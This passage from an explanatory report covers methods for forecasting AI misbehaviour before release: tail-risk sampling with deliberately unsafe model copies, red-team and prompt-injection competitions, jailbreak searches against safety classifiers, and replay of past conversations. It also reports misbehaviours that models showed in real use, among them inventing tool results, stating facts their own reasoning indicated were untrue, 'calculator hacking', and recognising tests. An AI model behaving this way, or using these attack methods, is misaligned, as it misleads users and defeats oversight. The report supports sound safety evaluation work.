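| Average error for the most dangerous question | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Average error for the share of questions above a danger threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
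| Average error for the chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 questions | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Forecasts that underestimated the most dangerous question | 34% | 72% |

When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth. In their broader comparison for the most dangerous question, 72% were. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describes the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer with one model and one forecast can't tell whether that forecast is among the accurate ones.

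Even a good forecast may be too imprecise for some decisions. If a forecast of 200 failures a week is accurate to within one order of magnitude, the actual number could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000. About a third of the forecasts were underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer to launch. The method might therefore be more useful for identifying risks than for approving a launch. If it predicts that some question will often succeed at full deployment, the developer should investigate even if the exact number is doubtful.

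The results were better in a smaller test that counted any answer containing the key piece of information, instead of one particular sentence. Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions, and the forecasts for the most dangerous question were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude. Sometimes a question in the larger set produced the information more than half the time although none in the test set had, and the forecasts predicted this in 75% of such cases. The researchers also tested multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power, under 100,000 sets of instructions from imaginary businesses, and the forecast for the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average.

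The overall risk can be high even when no individual question has a high elicitation probability. If a million questions each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data.

Their experiments covered increases of up to about a thousandfold. One week of full deployment would have 1,250 times as many conversations as the imaginary pilot's 800,000, just beyond that range, and a year would have 65,000 times as many. They expect the method to extend to billions of questions, but checking this would mean generating billions of answers.

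### An unsafe copy of the model

Small elicitation probabilities take many samples to measure. A tester who asks a question 500 times has only a 5% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed by applying importance weights to a model's answers instead of to users' questions.

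Angell and colleagues first make the model less safe. A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, and the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests gives a direction associated with refusing. When they partly remove that direction, the model complies with harmful requests more often. For other faults, such as flattery or invented facts, they add a direction that makes the fault more common.

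Researchers then generate answers from the unsafe version of the model and have another AI model judge which are harmful. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the original's failure rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

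A version that is too unsafe would give answers that the original almost never would, and the weights would vary widely. So Angell and colleagues blend the unsafe version with the original model and can switch back to the original after the first part of an answer. They use a tenth of the questions to find the settings that should give the steadiest estimates.

Their main test used 313 harmful questions and five small open models, without jailbreaks. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers generated 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%, so for both models, asking each question once missed most of the questions that could get a harmful answer.

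The weighted estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But they couldn't check estimates of much smaller probabilities, because 10,000 ordinary answers are too few to measure them reliably, and they left out questions with no failures among those answers. Even ten failures in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 5 and 18 per 10,000. Errors by the AI judge can also affect both methods in the same way, so agreement between them doesn't show that the judge is right.

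The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which a developer has but an outside tester may not. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions, with models that don't reason at length before answering. For longer conversations, they propose simulating the user's replies, but errors in the simulated replies would also affect the estimate.

### When the unsafe copy fails differently

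Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the original model fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does. Suppose the assistant recommends a fatal dose in two ways, by confusing two medicines or by misplacing a decimal point, and each happens once in a million answers. The unsafe version confuses medicines in 10% of its answers but still misplaces a decimal point only once in a million. In 1,000 of its answers, the developer would see about 100 confused medicines and almost certainly no misplaced decimal points. The estimate would be about half the true rate, and the developer could not tell from the data that it was too low. In the rare test that did include a misplaced decimal point, that one answer would have a weight of 1 and make the estimate about 500 times the true rate.

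Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They create the unsafe version by changing the model's weights, and limit the changes when a few answers begin to dominate the estimate. For simple events with probabilities from one in 10 million to one in a billion, such as a certain word or word fragment appearing, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. Because these events had reliable reference probabilities, the researchers could check their estimates for far rarer events than Angell and colleagues could. But they used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and a particular word is much easier to recognise than bad medical advice.

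*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) takes another approach. It compares a model before and after the safety training that made a failure rare, then shifts the model's word probabilities in the opposite direction until the failure becomes common. From one batch of answers, it estimates the amplified failure rate and how quickly that rate changes, and uses both to estimate the original rate. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. The method worked for failures as rare as about one in 100,000 with no more than about 1,000 graded answers.

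Reichherzer and colleagues also found under-coverage in practice. For short pieces of code that could fail in only one way, importance weights gave more accurate estimates than working back from the rate of change. For longer pieces that could fail in several ways, the weights were sometimes badly wrong because amplification hadn't reproduced every kind of failure. Working back from the rate of change avoided the largest errors there. A fatal recommendation can take many forms, so it is probably more like the longer code.

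Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate answers from the original model, without using an unsafe version, and repeatedly shift their sampling towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. This removes one source of mismatch, but somebody still has to judge which unfinished answers look dangerous. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that for the rarest events, existing estimators can collapse to zero or be systematically biased. A developer that gets an estimate of zero should therefore try a second method before believing it.

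### When users ask something else

Jones et al. and Angell et al. both assume that test questions come from the same distribution as questions at full deployment. Their methods can account for a larger number of questions, but not for a change in the kinds of question. Jones et al. suggest drawing test questions from past traffic or a small beta test, and note that attackers may change their questions in response to the model.

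Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. They had an AI model rewrite 309 of the harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one question about spreading hostility towards foreigners, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewrite. When the researchers sampled 100 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original questions produced at least one harmful answer, compared with 61% when they used the worst rewrite of each question.

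They then used 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But because they split the rewrites at random, most questions would have had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict risk from new wordings of familiar questions, which is easier than predicting it from new questions. The larger group was also only a little over twice the size of the smaller one, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast for groups up to hundreds of times larger.

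A developer can get closest to the right distribution by drawing hard contexts at random from recent traffic. An existing product as busy as the planned one would supply 10,000 hard contexts a week, so collecting the 50,000 in the example would take five weeks. Questions written by staff, or by people paid to attack the assistant, may be harder or easier than real ones, so their failure rate can't simply replace the 2%.

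Even real questions go out of date when people change how they ask. Suppose that after launch a new way of asking about missed tablets spreads online. A tenth of people in hard contexts use it, and the assistant fails 40% of them. The failure rate in hard contexts rises from 2% to 5.8%, and fatal recommendations rise from 200 to 580 a week, even though hard contexts are as common as the developer predicted.

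## What does red teaming add to a pilot stage?

A developer can sample questions about missed tablets to estimate how often the assistant answers them unsafely, because the people asking want a safe answer. But a fraudster keeps changing the question until the assistant fails. If one in 10,000 of the assistant's 100 million users would make a determined attempt to misuse it, full deployment would have 10,000 attackers, but a random pilot of 20,000 users would have about two, and they might hold back until launch.

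### Why attackers wait

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled when a country should use a secret method of attacking another's computers, given that using it now may make it unavailable later. The University Record's *University researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack* explains two of their concepts. *Stealth* is a method's ability to stay undiscovered when used, and *persistence* is its ability to stay undiscovered when unused.

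A simplified version treats both as probabilities and has only two periods, the pilot and the launch. Waiting pays if

persistence × gain at launch > gain in the pilot + stealth × gain at launch

or, rearranged, if

persistence − stealth > gain in the pilot / gain at launch

A hostile web page that steals from the assistant's users could reach 5,000 times as many people after launch as during the pilot. If the thief's gain grows in proportion, the thief gains more by waiting whenever holding the attack back raises its chance of working after launch by more than 0.02 percentage points. It probably does, because developers watch pilots closely and may block an attack they notice. But someone who only wants help writing malware gains about as much from the pilot as from the full release, so they have no reason to wait if they can get into the pilot.

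Even an attack during the pilot may reveal little. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* hypothesises that people who attack on a large scale save effort by keeping only one reliable exploit for each version of a program. Catching one of them would expose the weakness they exploit, but not others they had no need to look for.

### Adding attackers to a pilot

*Red teaming* means authorised attempts to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its developer finds the weaknesses before others do. A developer can add a red-team arm, a group of paid attackers, to a stage alongside the ordinary users. The attackers should face the same model, tools and safeguards as the pilot's users, or their results will apply to a different product.

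*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed red-teaming design. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent a route to serious harm. Each red teamer tries to get useful answers to as many as possible, which produces a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent evading the safeguards. In the paper's example, the safeguards have to stop a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer therefore hires people who are better than such a novice at evading safeguards, and gives them at least the money, information and access to black markets that the novice would have.

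A red team's incentives need as much care as its skill. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a wage plus a bonus for success, and members of the public only for success. Team members should not own shares in the developer, because they would then profit from a launch. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving the red team extra advantages, since a real attacker may put in much more effort. It also recommends keeping the team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

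Account bans are awkward to test because a banned attacker stops producing results. Clymer and colleagues leave the accounts open, tell attackers when a ban would have happened, and add the time they would have lost. A second team measures this lost time by trying to get new accounts.

Attacking a service usually breaks its terms and may break the law. The developer should therefore promise in writing not to sue or ban participants who follow the rules, and state which data and outside systems they must leave alone. Even with this protection, a red team can't, for example, open accounts with stolen identities, so Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement to account for illegal methods.

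The developer should report the red team's results separately from the pilot's ordinary failures. If attackers succeed 400 times in 20,000 attempts, adding those successes to the pilot's 168 ordinary failures would more than triple the count, and the total would describe neither ordinary use nor attacks. Importance weights can't correct this, because nobody knows how often people will attempt such attacks after launch.

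### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that the tested version has a weakness, but a failed attack is harder to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against counting each prompt as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start over, with no shared notes.

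The bound that red teaming gives on an attack's chance of success can depend heavily on whether attackers or prompts are counted as trials. If 30 people each spend a week attacking the assistant, send 1,000 prompts apiece and all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of similar attackers who would succeed in a week. Treating the 30,000 prompts as independent would give a bound of one in 10,000 per prompt, which sounds far more reassuring. Neither figure covers attackers who are more skilled or persist for a month.

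Kaur also wants developers to test the red team on a system they know is weak. If the team breaks weak systems 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time, one failure to break a system divides the odds that it is weak by nine. If the team instead breaks acceptable systems 85% of the time, five failures divide the odds by only about 7.6. A team that can break almost anything is useful for finding faults, but its success rate does little to distinguish acceptable systems from weak ones.

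### A public test of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two rounds of human attacks on classifiers that stop Claude from giving dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions with one universal jailbreak. Nobody succeeded, although Anthropic offered up to $15,000. However, this prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic developed a more practical version, which cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%.

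Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by classifiers from 3 to 10 February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats on eight questions, one per level. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did in the next two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

If the test had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic would have had a clean result. The prizes may have made a difference, since Anthropic announced them only on the third day, but the test can't separate their effect from that of extra time.

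The earlier failure to find a universal jailbreak was also weaker evidence than 3,000 hours of red teaming might suggest. If one in 339 participants could find such a jailbreak, a group of 183 would still have a 58% chance of finding none. This comparison is rough because the two rounds used different questions and systems.

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, was disappointed that Anthropic's first round counted only universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on just some of the questions would also have shown a worrying gap. In the public test, all 339 participants passed the first level. But that test was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough and Anthropic didn't update its classifiers during the week, though it could have done so in service.

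Anthropic kept paying people to attack the system. In May 2025, it moved the participants in a follow-up bounty on to the classifiers for its new model, Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). Paid red-teamers and several outside organisations, including UK AISI, tested a successor to the system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026).

### Claude in Chrome

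In 2025 Anthropic also gave 1,000 subscribers a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Its main danger is *prompt injection*, in which a web page or e-mail contains instructions that the model follows as if they came from its user. Choosing trustworthy users doesn't keep attackers out, because attackers can write a malicious page without joining the pilot. But few would do so to reach only 1,000 people. Anthropic also removed some of the most attractive targets by blocking financial sites and asking for testers without sensitive set-ups.

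Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) relied on simulated attacks. Across 123 test cases in 29 scenarios, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. On a separate set of four kinds of browser attack, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

Three months later, Anthropic tested the extension with an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

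| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards had halved the attack success rate in the first test, but against the adaptive attacker they reduced it by only 5–22%. The improved safeguards removed about four fifths of the remaining successes for every model. Anthropic cited this progress when it opened the extension to all Max plan subscribers in November, but warned that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. It opened the extension to its other paid plans in December.

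Anthropic had wanted to use the pilot to observe real requests, websites and malicious content that internal tests couldn't reproduce. But the figures it gave for the November expansion came from the simulated attacker.

By mid-2026, Anthropic was reporting an attack success rate below 0.08% for the extension with Opus 4.8. The first test was different, so the drop from its 11.2% doesn't show that the extension had become 140 times safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often draw conclusions about safety from attack success rates that aren't comparable. The columns of the table are a fairer comparison, since each model faced the same attacker with each set of safeguards.

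### 464 attackers and 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Participants tried to make AI agents do something harmful by planting text in material the agents had to read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's reply also gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed on some attempts, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

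A 0.5% success rate offers little protection if attackers can keep trying. With 200 independent attempts, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate is also an average across tasks with very different results. Nobody broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of its 37 scenarios.

A few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A developer that recruited 20 of the 464 participants at random would have had a 4% chance of including that person, so a small red team can easily miss a weakness that one skilled outsider would find.

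Dziemian and colleagues treat these percentages as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could read the agent's conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often real attacks succeed.

The organisers gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models. They have kept repeating the competition because old attacks soon stop being a good test of new models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026, as well as a new bounty for attacks on agents in the form companies offer them.

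### 700,000 GPU hours

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It judged each jailbreak by how many hacking tasks the model could complete with it. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak barely reduced the model's success rate, from 83.6% to 83.0%. With blocking on, the model still completed 10% of the tasks using that jailbreak. This fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

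That zero applies to one jailbreak, and people were still finding others. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours. It had help that a criminal wouldn't get, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and immediate access to the classifiers' results. Four private firms with extra access also tested the safeguards over more than a month. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

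OpenAI thinks any model probably has some jailbreaks, and its case for launching didn't depend on having found them all. It aims to make finding them slow and costly, and it continued automated and outside testing after launch. UK AISI's experts succeeded quickly, so the GPU hours can't show how slow and costly the search will be for people.

### From attacks to a rate of misuse

The number of successful attacks after launch depends on how many people try, how long they persist and how hard the safeguards are to evade. Red teaming provides evidence only about the last of these. Clymer and colleagues use expert estimates for the rest, as well as for how much damage a successful attack would do and how likely an attacker would be to succeed without the assistant.

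If evading the assistant's safeguards takes 40 hours, experts might guess that 5% of would-be attackers would persist that long. Then 10 would succeed if there were 200 would-be attackers, and 1,000 would succeed if there were 20,000. More red teaming could improve the 40-hour estimate but wouldn't narrow this hundredfold range, which comes from the number of would-be attackers. Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but they think it is generally better than no model.

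The 40 hours can also suddenly drop to almost nothing if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk then takes three months to pass the developer's limit, because attackers still need time to carry out their plans. A developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month would be in time in that case, but too late for harms that take only a few days.

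### Can discovery curves show how many weaknesses remain?

A discovery curve plots the number of different weaknesses found against the effort spent looking. If it levels off, the developer may hope that few remain.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, makes this idea more precise by borrowing from ecologists, who estimate how many species they haven't seen from the number they have seen only once or twice. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same approach. The chance of finding something new on the next attempt is roughly

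weaknesses found exactly once / attempts so far

and a standard ecological estimate of the number still unseen is

(weaknesses found exactly once)² / (2 × weaknesses found exactly twice)

If red teamers make 10,000 attempts on the assistant and find 60 weaknesses, 20 of them only once and 10 exactly twice, the next attempt has a 0.2% chance of revealing a new one. About 20 weaknesses remain undiscovered, and another 10,000 attempts should reveal around 13 of them.

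Böhme tested such estimates on six programs, using an automated tool that chose new inputs based on earlier results. The estimates became more accurate as testing continued, despite these adaptive choices, but they covered only weaknesses that the tool could find.

Another method estimates how many weaknesses remain by comparing what two teams find. If one team finds 30, the other finds 20 and 12 are the same, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. Together they have found 38, which leaves an estimated 12. If both teams start from the same published tricks, they might share 18 finds instead, and the estimate would fall to about one remaining weakness, even if neither team had tried anything unusual. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which the developer leaves the first team's finds unfixed until the second team has finished. It adds that the estimate may have little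 value if programmers are changing the software quickly. AI developers usually are.

Red-team records may count successful attacks rather than distinct weaknesses. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the number of successful attacks rose almost linearly with attempts, and no model's curve levelled off permanently. Attackers weren't running out of ways to succeed, but they could reuse one weakness many times with different wording, so the curves don't measure how many weaknesses there were.

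A more basic objection is that attackers invent new methods, so the set of weaknesses they can find keeps growing. In Anthropic's public test, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants had done so two days later. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) finds no reason to believe that the supply of undiscovered weaknesses is limited in practice. Spring recommends putting more effort into distributing repairs quickly and building systems that can withstand a successful attack.

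A discovery curve is therefore more useful for delaying a launch than for approving one. If the assistant's red team is still finding serious new weaknesses every day, the developer has a good reason not to admit more users. If the team stops finding them, the developer should bring in new attackers with different methods before concluding that few remain.

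## Can replaying past conversations forecast a release?

Paid attackers can reveal what determined people can get an assistant to do, and enriched tests can reveal how it handles known hard questions. A developer also wants to know how often the assistant will misbehave across everything people ordinarily ask. A developer that already has a popular product can study this before anyone uses the new model, using records of what people asked the old one.

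*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations to forecast a release and how accurate its forecasts have been. The paper calls this method *deployment simulation*.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The developer draws a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations. For each one, the new model receives the conversation up to and including that message and writes its own reply in place of the old model's. If the sample includes the third question in a conversation about a medicine, the new model receives the first two questions with the old model's answers, and answers only the third.

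An automated auditor then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking. The developer adds any that the auditor finds to its list and freezes its method of measuring each item. OpenAI's method is a set of written instructions for an AI grader. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.

After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. It checks whether it overlooked any important fault, whether the rate of each known fault rose or fell as predicted, and how close the forecast rates were to the actual ones. Because it froze the measurements, it can't redefine a fault afterwards to make a forecast look better.

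These forecasts are rates per reply. If the imaginary assistant gives five replies per conversation, a forecast of 12 per 100,000 replies means 600,000 bad replies a week at full deployment.

### Twenty kinds of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to claiming to work in the background.

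The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, improved the simulation after release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day. They therefore couldn't fit the new forecasts to the results, but OpenAI didn't have those forecasts when it decided to release the model.

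OpenAI usually tests for disallowed content with difficult prompts, which are real conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had given a bad answer on the test, so it couldn't predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. Only four of the 13 cases came from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts, though the simulation predicted all four correctly.

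Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger, as some of the GPT-5.4 results show. All rates in the table are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
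|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. It did worst on *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while a forecast of no change from the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

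### Did the simulation beat last time's rates?

Williams and colleagues had predicted that their forecasts would beat the assumption that every rate stays the same. They scored both with

score = −(*r* ln *p* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *p*))

where *r* is the real rate and *p* the forecast, and a lower score is better. The same proportional error costs more when a fault is common. Halving the rate of a fault that occurs 200 times in 100,000 replies costs about 100 times as much as halving the rate of one that occurs twice.

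The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). Its loss on untrue facts almost exactly cancelled its large gain on false claims about tools, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

The simulation compared better with the old rate when rates changed a lot. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody can identify those categories before release. Selecting them afterwards also guarantees that the old rate will be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. The overall result is therefore a fairer guide to what a developer gains. A developer could sensibly start from the old rate and investigate wherever the simulation predicts a large change.

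The simulation compared more favourably with tests on difficult prompts. Its forecasts were more accurate than rates the researchers derived from those tests in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Before the researchers corrected errors in their inputs, the simulation had been more accurate in 8 of 9. They found the errors after seeing the real results, so they don't treat the corrected result as confirming their prediction.

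### One new fault

Williams and colleagues found that their auditor would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. They knew of no other significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT over the period. This is encouraging, but it is a single success, identified in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common. The method would also have badly underestimated the rate of calculator hacking in a later model.

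The auditor found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers calculated that this could rule out new faults more common than about one in 35,000 replies, if the auditor notices every fault that appears at least ten times. A fault slightly rarer than that could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies.

### Imperfect replays and changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product, or because people's conversations have changed. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations once they existed:

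forecast / real rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / real rate)

Both rates in the first ratio come from replays with GPT-5.4, so that ratio measures the effect of changed conversations. The second ratio measures the error from the replay itself. If the replay halves the rate of a fault but the old conversations were twice as likely to provoke it, the two errors cancel and the forecast looks perfect.

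Most of the largest errors came from imperfect replays. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging for the method, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict its users. But the 2.5 figure comes from fairly similar models released a few months apart, and the researchers warn against applying it to a model that can do very different things.

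People's use of a model also drifts between releases. The rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between models, though the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI also altered the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so changes in users' behaviour don't explain all of the variation.

Drift is a reason to replay recent conversations. The newest GPT-5.2 conversations in the study were nearly six weeks older than the first GPT-5.4 conversations used to check the forecasts, and the researchers now think a more recent sample might have been better. A longer period, however, evens out seasonal changes, such as exams. For the imaginary developer, a random sample from the latest full weeks would be safer than the most recent million conversations. Its existing product could supply a million in ten minutes if it is as busy as the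 new one will be, but ten minutes on a Tuesday morning would overrepresent countries where people were awake.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. This is a common problem with written test questions, which often look like exams or ask for a file with a telltale name. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests, the model labelled 98.9–100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

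The model's written reasoning gave similar results. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replays and 62–76% of traditional alignment tests. This suggests that replay largely removes the problem for ordinary chat.

The evidence is less reassuring for newer coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of coding tasks in which Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% when several models originally did the work. Later models may therefore find it easier to recognise a replay that GPT-5.2 couldn't distinguish from real use. These rates are a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

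### Simulating a coding agent's tools

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, such as reading files, running programs and sending requests to other computers. Replaying those actions on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model write the response each tool would probably have given.

The test used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. An AI judge saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and guessed which was real. With a basic simulator, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. An improved simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With that simulator, the judge picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected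 from random guessing.

The simulations were somewhat less realistic in later use. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated endings won 42% of comparisons in the GPT-5.6 card and 42.6% in the Astra card. Even a score of 50% would show only that one judge couldn't tell simulated endings from real ones. A better check is whether the replay reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, OpenAI found the rates only just agreed within the margin of error.

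On 54,218 internal tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 actions by Astra that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model voiced awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flagged actions, so voiced awareness doesn't explain the improvement. Both models received the same tasks, so differences in what staff asked for can't explain it either.

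### Conversations that anyone can replay

Outside researchers can't usually obtain a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their chats. Replaying 100,000 of them with newer models gave forecasts that were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

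Some errors were much larger than these averages. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that 95% of WildChat forecasts for five models were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts were far worse for faults involving tool use and long tasks, which people rarely asked of chatbots in 2023. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

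Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which can show whether the model knew a statement was false. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. Eleven of the models had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models the same way. But the judge may favour OpenAI's models, and both methods may partly measure general quality rather than serious misalignment. WildChat is probably good enough for questioning a company's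 claim that one model is much safer than another, but not for checking a precise rate.

### Forecasts in system cards

For its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 replay conversations from GPT-5.5's users. Comparing the two simulations removes some of the errors they share. If the replay misses half the instances of a fault for both models, both rates will be too low but their ratio will still be right.

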